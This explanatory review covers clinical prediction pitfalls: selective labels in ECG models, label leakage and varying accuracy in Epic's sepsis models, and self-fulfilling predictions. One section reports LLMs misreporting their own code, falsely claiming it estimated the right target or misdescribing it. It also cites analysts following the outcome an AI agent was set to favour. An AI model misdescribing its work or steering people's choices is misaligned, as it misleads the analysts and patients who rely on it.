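Diagnoses that require a test are especially hard to predict safely, because only tested patients have labels, and this selection can reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in an electrocardiogram (ECG). Only an invasive test confirms the condition, and some forms of it leave the ECG normal. Suppose 5 percent of patients with a normal ECG have such a form, and doctors, going by symptoms, test 90 percent of those patients and 10 percent of the rest. Then 32 percent of the tested patients have the disease, compared with 0.6 percent of the untested. A model trained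 only on tested patients will therefore treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in hospital data when they trained three models to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass operation. Among patients who had the invasive test, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the same scores predicted death and other major cardiac events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, because those events are an imperfect sign of missed disease. However, models trained on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached only 0.31.

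Developers in other fields must also choose what to predict. Hospitals disagree about what counts as sepsis, and courts can predict either arrests or missed hearings. Auditors who didn't question the choice of target could have approved the cost model. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit state who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they think the proxy represents the aim.

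### Do language models choose better targets?

A cost model contains no information about why some patients cost less. The text used to train large language models may include the explanation, and even the 2019 study itself. Analysts increasingly use large language models to write predictive models, so it matters whether the language models apply that knowledge.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested part of this ability. It tested whether language models notice that past decisions changed the recorded outcomes, but not whether they pick good proxies. For example, a child whose family received services after an investigation may look low-risk in the records because the services worked. The right target is $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, where *X* is a person's recorded features and *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention. A model fitted to all the records instead estimates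 $E[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under whatever the agency did in the past.

The experiment had three settings:

- In child welfare, the target was the risk that someone reports a child to the hotline again within six months if the agency doesn't investigate. The records were synthetic.
- In health care, it was a patient's cost without care management. Zhang and Coston used synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, and kept cost as the outcome while noting that it is an imperfect proxy for need.
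- In employment, it was a jobseeker's earnings without a training programme, based on data from a well-known US experiment and a comparison group.

Each request described the data, included ten rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions: fitting the model only to people who had not received the intervention, using the intervention as an input and setting it to zero for predictions, or re-weighting the untreated cases to represent everyone. They tested six models in August 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and five newer ones in September (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5). Every model answered each of seven versions of the request 30 times per dataset, for 9,240 responses. The table gives the share of responses with suitable code for three of the seven versions.

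| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
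| Exact target, assumption and procedure | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, the newer models differed widely. In child welfare, Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 responses, Fable 5.1 in 7, GPT-6 Sol in 3, and Astra and Sonnet 5.5 in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models scored higher on employment because their training text included the many papers on the employment dataset.

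The near-perfect scores with a plain description are less impressive than they look, because an analyst who can write that description has already identified the problem. The description included the possibility that screening might protect children and that outcomes might therefore differ between the two groups. It also included the rule that the code could use the screening decision only during training.

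The newer models often described the problem in their explanations but left it in their code. This happened in 57 percent of child welfare responses, 40 percent of health care responses and 14 percent of employment responses without guidance. In 109 of these 167 cases, the response at least included a warning that the predictions did not estimate what would happen without intervention. False assurances were rarer. With plain descriptions of the setting, 8.1 percent of the August models' responses contained a false claim that the code estimated the right target, or misdescribed the code, compared with 0.15 percent of the September models' responses.

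Even suitable code depends on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded features, the past decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without the intervention. The data cannot confirm this. If hotline workers dismissed calls for good reasons they never recorded, a model fitted to the dismissed cases will still understate the risk for the others. When the request told the models to train only on untreated cases, 2.4 percent of suitable responses from the August models and 21.1 percent of those from the September models mentioned any such assumption.

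Opus 4.8 scored all the responses, including its own, but its verdicts on the code agreed with an author's in 104 of 105 cases in the main check on newer models. A more serious limitation is that nobody ran the code, so the study doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes would do. In the health data, only 0.9 percent of records belong to enrolled patients, so ignoring enrolment might barely change most predictions. In the child welfare data, the agency investigated about 51 percent of cases, and investigation lowered the average risk from 30 to 10 percent. If investigations had been unrelated to risk, a model that ignored them would predict an average of about 20 percent when the correct figure is 30. The study also has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether analysts would do better without help.

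A side check of whether models recognised the health data provides the closest evidence on proxies. Opus 4.8 linked health costs to historical differences in access to care in 6 of 30 responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 30. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano did not do so in any of their 60 combined responses. The requests had asked for a prediction of cost, so the models raised the issue unprompted, but too rarely to rely on. An analyst may not question the choice of outcome either. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

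## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early symptoms are vague and clinicians miss cases, so an accurate early warning could save lives. Many US hospitals get their warnings from Epic Systems, whose medical records software serves 54 percent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Epic has released two versions of its sepsis model. The first gave little early warning because it mostly flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. The second ranks patients by risk much better, but its accuracy differs between hospitals and most of its alerts are false.

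### The first version at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a regression formula that turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7 percent). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

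At the threshold score of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalisations and still missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and clinicians were already treating many of them. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one patient whom an alert might have helped for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

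Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model and choose their own thresholds, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This answers part of the criticism, because a lower threshold would have caught more of the missed cases, though it would also have caused more false alarms. But Michigan's threshold was already within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and changing it would not have improved the model's AUROC of 0.63.

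Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition, but he objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and departments and that clinicians overlook some cases. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would probably have no billing code for it, and so would appear in the training data as not having sepsis.

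### Inputs that record suspicion

The billing codes were a proxy target, like the costs in the care management model. Version 1 also had a problem with its inputs, which included antibiotics. Clinicians give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because treatment had already begun. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

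Leakage can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect sepsis early in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the other 90, and they order antibiotics for all 17. A model whose only input is the antibiotic order then has an AUROC of 0.85 (counting ties as half), although its score only reflects what the doctors already suspect. Before the doctors place their orders, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

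Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they calculated version 1's accuracy from each patient's highest score three times, each time ignoring more of the later scores. The orders in the last row of the table are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

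| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest scores, the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well. Changing only the timing of the scores lowers the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62, a larger gap than that between Epic's figures and Michigan's. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. A validation that uses only scores from before that point therefore still credits the model for many patients whom clinicians had already recognised.

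The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 could reflect a lack of data as well as leakage, because earlier scores draw on less information. Patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Lack of data could therefore account for more than half of the decline in Epic's model, and the remaining 0.06 is the better evidence of leakage. The cause matters little to a hospital, because a score that ranks patients no better than chance until clinicians act can't warn them in time.

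### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Researchers treat an infection as suspected when a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

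The largest outside test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the sites, the team chose a threshold for each at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

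| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

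Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, where the older model had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7 to 14 percent. Even so, at least 74 percent of the patients flagged by version 2 did not develop sepsis. For Michigan, the PPV formula gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.041}{0.60 \times 0.041 + 0.17 \times 0.959} = \frac{0.0246}{0.1876} \approx 13\%$$

Over the four months of the study, these rates correspond to about 51 flagged patients a day, of whom about 7 developed sepsis.

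The site with the best AUROC doesn't have the best PPV because its base rate of sepsis is lower. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, MetroHealth's PPV would be about 39 percent. If Michigan had MetroHealth's base rate and kept its own false alarm rate, its PPV would drop to about 6 percent.

The thresholds differ even more than the AUROCs. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital also can't work out the right threshold just by weighing misses against false alarms, because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 percent risk. It first has to measure how often sepsis follows each score among its own patients.

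The last row of the table also qualifies the 60 percent figure. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity is about 42 percent at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. Missing them may do little harm, since clinicians had already recognised sepsis in most of them or were about to, but the model could not have helped with these cases.

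### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

Wong and colleagues found that version 2 of the Epic sepsis model performed better in hospitals where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later, in patients already in hospital for something else, is more complicated and harder to predict. Version 1 similarly performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

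A model's AUROC at a hospital also depends on how many of the patients are obviously not septic. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a non-septic one 75 percent of the time when both are ill enough to be admitted, and 98 percent of the time when the non-septic patient is well enough to go home from the emergency department. If 70 percent of the non-septic patients go home, the overall AUROC is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.91. On a ward with only admitted patients, the same model's AUROC would be 0.75.

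Results were similar at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters, 68 percent of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. For predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The 0.92 at MetroHealth, where the median stay was 0.2 days, may therefore partly reflect the mix of patients.

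A model can keep its accuracy when it moves to a new site. Wong and colleagues note that version 2's AUROCs are generally lower than those reported from a validation of Duke University's Sepsis Watch model at several outside sites. Because the mix of patients strongly affects the AUROC, the comparison can't show which model would do better in the same hospital.

Patients can also change within one hospital. Version 1's alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*. Michigan reportedly switched its alerts off that spring. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in the number of alerts. When a shift in the inputs raises many patients' scores together, more of them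 cross the alert threshold, but their order barely changes. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore have missed the change, although its nurses would have noticed the extra alerts.

### One patient, hundreds of scores

The figures for version 2 so far mostly count each patient once, and the model succeeds if the patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But the model computes a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic. When Wong and colleagues counted each score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was between 2 and 4 percent at all four sites.

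The difference comes mostly from whether PPV is calculated per patient or per score. Suppose one patient develops sepsis 24 hours after admission, and her score is above the threshold for the last 20 of those hours. A second patient never develops sepsis, but his score stays above the threshold for three days. Per patient, one flag is correct and one is false, so the PPV is 50 percent. Per score, with a new score every 15 minutes, the first patient has 80 flags, of which only the 16 in the last four hours before sepsis are correct, and the second has 288 false flags. The PPV is then 16 out of 368, or 4 percent.

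The number of alerts per case of sepsis also depends on the window in which an alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case if the window is 12 hours, and 4 to 8 if a correct alert can come at any time in the stay. The longer window suits a hospital that uses the alert to put a patient on a watch list, but it is too long if each alert is supposed to send a doctor to the bedside at once.

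In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue that counting per patient is also biased. They applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score, and the PPV was 14.5 percent per patient and 4 percent per score. For the per-patient analysis, they compared the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score during the whole stay of a patient without sepsis. This method discards false alerts earlier in the stays of patients who later become septic. Patients without sepsis also leave sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm.

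Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is lower than the corresponding figures in other studies. Wong and colleagues reported per-score AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Lack of local tuning may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's AUROC doesn't improve if it gives higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis is more common.

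Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alerts on a patient for eight hours. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues applied a similar rule, the AUROC per score fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later become septic often trigger an early alert that counts as false, and that the rule then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that tests the model without its silencing rule may therefore overestimate how useful the alerts will be to its staff.

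### Three definitions of sepsis

The same model tested on the same patients gets different results when the definition of sepsis changes. Dutta and colleagues compared Sepsis-3 with two definitions used by US government agencies: SEP-1, the basis for reporting hospital quality to Medicare, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track how common sepsis is. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.

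| Definition | Cases | Base rate | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Dutta and colleagues say that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. Its PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Much of the difference in PPV comes from the higher base rate of sepsis under Sepsis-3. A flagged patient is about four times as likely as the average patient to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, and almost six times as likely under SEP-1.

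None of the definitions establishes when treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would begin antibiotics. On average, the clinicians said they would have started 7.0 hours before the onset under Sepsis-3. At Emory, MetroHealth and Mass General Brigham, the median warning was shorter than 7.0 hours, so a correct alert could still come after an attentive clinician would have acted. However, a clinician reading a case description for a survey about sepsis is probably quicker to suspect it than one on a busy ward.

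### Does version 2 still follow the clinicians?

The evidence suggests that version 2 has much less leakage than version 1, though its inputs still include medicines and procedures, which could cause the same problem. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

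Those hospitals were using the alerts during the study, which could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself could help a patient count as having sepsis. The effect is probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common than before the new model, and the sites had already been using version 1's alerts. At Mass General Brigham, where staff never saw the scores, the overall AUROC was similar, at 0.89.

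Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they removed scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They write in their discussion that accuracy did not degrade significantly under any definition, which seems inconsistent with that drop. Wong and colleagues found a loss of at most 0.02 for lactate orders. How much version 2 still depends on clinicians' suspicion may therefore vary with the hospital or with how researchers remove the later scores.

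These tests cannot measure the cases that matter most, the ones that clinicians miss. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, requires a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient who received neither is counted as not having sepsis, and an alert on that patient is counted as false. This is a form of the selective labels problem, and it could make the model look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the model flags such patients.

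### From alerts to deaths

Even an early, correct alert helps only if it changes the treatment. The evidence for version 1 is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the model. Dutta and colleagues cite another in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after one hospital introduced alerts from version 1 than before.

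That would be a very large benefit, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may also record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of the patients die. After it introduces alerts, its doctors also record 80 mild cases that they would previously have coded as ordinary infections, and 2 of those patients die. The odds of death fall from 20/80 to 22/158, a drop of 44 percent, although the alerts have saved nobody. Recorded cases must rise by 80 percent to produce the whole drop in this way, so the alerts may have had some real effect, but the comparison can't show how much.

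A randomised trial would avoid the problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without alerts and comparing deaths between the groups. Wong and colleagues cite one randomised trial of an early warning system in an emergency department, but its aim was to get antibiotics to patients sooner. According to Dutta and colleagues, the before-and-after study is the only one to show a potential improvement in outcomes with Epic's model, and few of the thousands of published sepsis models have shown any clinical impact. By their account, no trial has shown that Epic's alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and the scores at Mass General Brigham were hidden, so neither study shows whether version 2's better ranking has helped patients.

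Until such a trial exists, the safe use of version 2 depends largely on what staff do with an alert. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's net benefit, which weighs the cases it catches against its false alarms, and found a benefit only when a false alarm is much less serious than a miss. That condition is met when an alert prompts a nurse to make a quick bedside check, but it would not be met if staff started antibiotics based on the score alone, because at every threshold tested, at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

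## When past treatment hides the risk

Clinicians' decisions can enter a model's inputs, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model. They also change the outcomes a model learns to predict. Patients who receive good treatment die less often, so a dangerous condition can look mild in old records. A model trained on those records predicts how patients fare with the care they usually get. If a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care, it may withhold treatment from the people who need it most.

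### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from Pittsburgh in the 1990s. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described a project at the city's university medical center to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 hospital patients with pneumonia and tested them on another 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and a program that learned if-then rules.

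*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a project to predict pneumonia deaths did not use its most accurate models, the neural networks. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the set of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9 percent died, the lead was about 0.02. But another of the project's models, a rule learner, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that it lowered their risk below the average.

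The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

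Ambrosino and colleagues gave their rule learner different penalties for different kinds of error. Such penalties can make a program's recommendations more cautious for all patients, but they would not have corrected the asthma rule. Most asthmatics in the records survived, so the program would have counted a recommendation to send them home as correct.

### A prediction that defeats itself

Suppose 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and 100 of them also have asthma. Of the asthmatics, 8 percent die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. Of the other patients, 12 percent die in hospital. A model trained on the records predicts a risk of 8 percent for asthmatics and 12 percent for everyone else. The hospital then starts admitting only patients whose predicted risk is at least 10 percent.

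| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 asthmatics | 8 | 20 |
| Deaths among 900 others | 108 | 108 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the old records, and a test on held-out records would confirm it. Once the hospital acts on the predictions, it sends home the patients in most danger, and 12 more of them die.

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes it less accurate, and self-fulfilling if acting on it helps make it true. Either can be good or bad. When a doctor prescribes a drug because a patient has a high predicted risk of a heart attack, both hope the prediction turns out wrong. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious than the asthma case. Unexpected deaths among asthmatics would at least alert the hospital,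 whereas a bad outcome that matches the prediction looks unavoidable.

### A prognosis that shortens lives

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise using it less because of its side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

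Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 percent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive with it and 25 percent without. After the hospital adopts the model, 15 more patients die within six months, while the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

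Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call it harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They derive their results for a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the event is above a threshold. They also assume that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same.

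Under these assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment makes the predicted event more likely in both groups. The old policy treated both groups alike and the new one treats only the higher-scoring group, so only one group's treatment changes. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the lower-scoring group loses the treatment and its event rate falls. If it used to treat no one, the higher-scoring group gains the treatment and its event rate rises. The gap between the two rates widens in both cases. With only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of the sensitivity and the share of non-events that the model leaves unflagged, and both increase as the gap widens.

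In the proof about harm, only one group's outcomes can change, so the model is harmful exactly when the hospital takes an effective treatment away from that group or gives it a damaging one. This condition doesn't include the model's accuracy on old records, so good validation results, even from other hospitals, cannot rule out harm.

Whether a rise in AUROC is good news depends on whom the hospital treats now and whom it treated before:

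| Patients treated under the new rule | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the first row and the pneumonia example in the third. In the last row, a hospital starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, the AUROC falls, and the hospital may withdraw a model that is saving lives. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. But few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and changes in the mix of patients also affect the AUROC. The team recommends using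 the table only to review models that hospitals deployed without a proper test.

### What unchanged calibration implies

Calibration behaves differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or it has no effect on the outcome. Let π(*x*) be 1 if a policy treats group *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let μ(*x*) be the share of the group in which the event occurs under that policy. With $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for the outcomes with and without treatment,

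$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x)-\mu_{\text{old}}(x)=\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\,\big(P(Y_1=1\mid x)-P(Y_0=1\mid x)\big)$$

If the model is calibrated both before and afterwards, its score for the group equals both $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$. The left side is then zero, so one of the two factors on the right must also be zero.

A model whose calibration survives deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions when the treatment itself does harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that such a model is useless. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, nobody's survival would have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The Medicare model of Kleinberg and colleagues is similarly meant to identify patients who will die too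 soon to benefit from a new hip.

The proof also relies on the two groups having different scores. A model with many inputs may give the same score to two kinds of patients, and if the new policy helps one kind as much as it hurts the other, the score stays calibrated.

Checking calibration would reveal the change in both worked examples. In the cancer case, the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 25 percent survive. But a new treatment that saved patients would also make the model miscalibrated, so the hospital still has to find out why the outcomes changed.

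### Where retraining leads

Developers often respond to lost accuracy by retraining the model on newer records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of what happens when those records depend on the model itself. Let θ be the model's settings, *D*(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on the model, and ℓ a measure of error. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it induces:

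$$PR(\theta)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The theory distinguishes stable and optimal points:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}PR(\theta)$$

A stable model is the most accurate one for the data its use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. A model can have either property without the other.

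In the pneumonia example, retraining never stabilises. Of the asthmatics sent home in the first round, 20 percent die, so the retrained model sends asthmatics to hospital. Only 8 percent die there, so the next model sends them home again, and 12 extra patients die in every second round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under two conditions. The error measure must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upwards everywhere around a single lowest point, and small changes in the model must cause only small changes in the data. A threshold breaks the second condition, because a rise in predicted risk from 9.9 to 10.1 percent moves a patient from home to hospital.

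Suppose instead that the share of asthmatics doctors send to intensive care rises in proportion to the predicted risk, reaching 100 percent at a prediction of 20 percent. If the model predicts *r* percent, 20 − 0.6*r* percent die. Starting from a prediction of 8 percent, repeated retraining gives predictions of 15.2, 10.9 and 13.5 percent, and eventually settles at 12.5 percent. That prediction is correct, but more than a third of the asthmatics miss intensive care. If the model always predicted 20 percent, all of them would receive intensive care and only 8 percent would die.

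Retraining the cancer model makes the harm permanent. The new records show 25 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the retrained model predicts 25 percent and the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy. The model is calibrated again, but the hospital no longer collects any evidence that radiotherapy would help these patients.

The records a hospital starts with can also determine which prediction it ends up with. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted survival above 30 percent, both 40 and 25 percent are stable predictions for fast-growing tumours. If its old records come from treated patients, it predicts 40 percent, treats new patients, and observes 40 percent. If they come from untreated patients, it predicts 25 percent, withholds treatment, and observes 25 percent.

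Searching for the optimal point, the model with the lowest performative risk, would not help here, because its predictions lead to withholding the treatment. The outcomes of untreated patients are easier to predict. When a predicted probability *p* is correct, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 40 percent and 0.19 at 25 percent.

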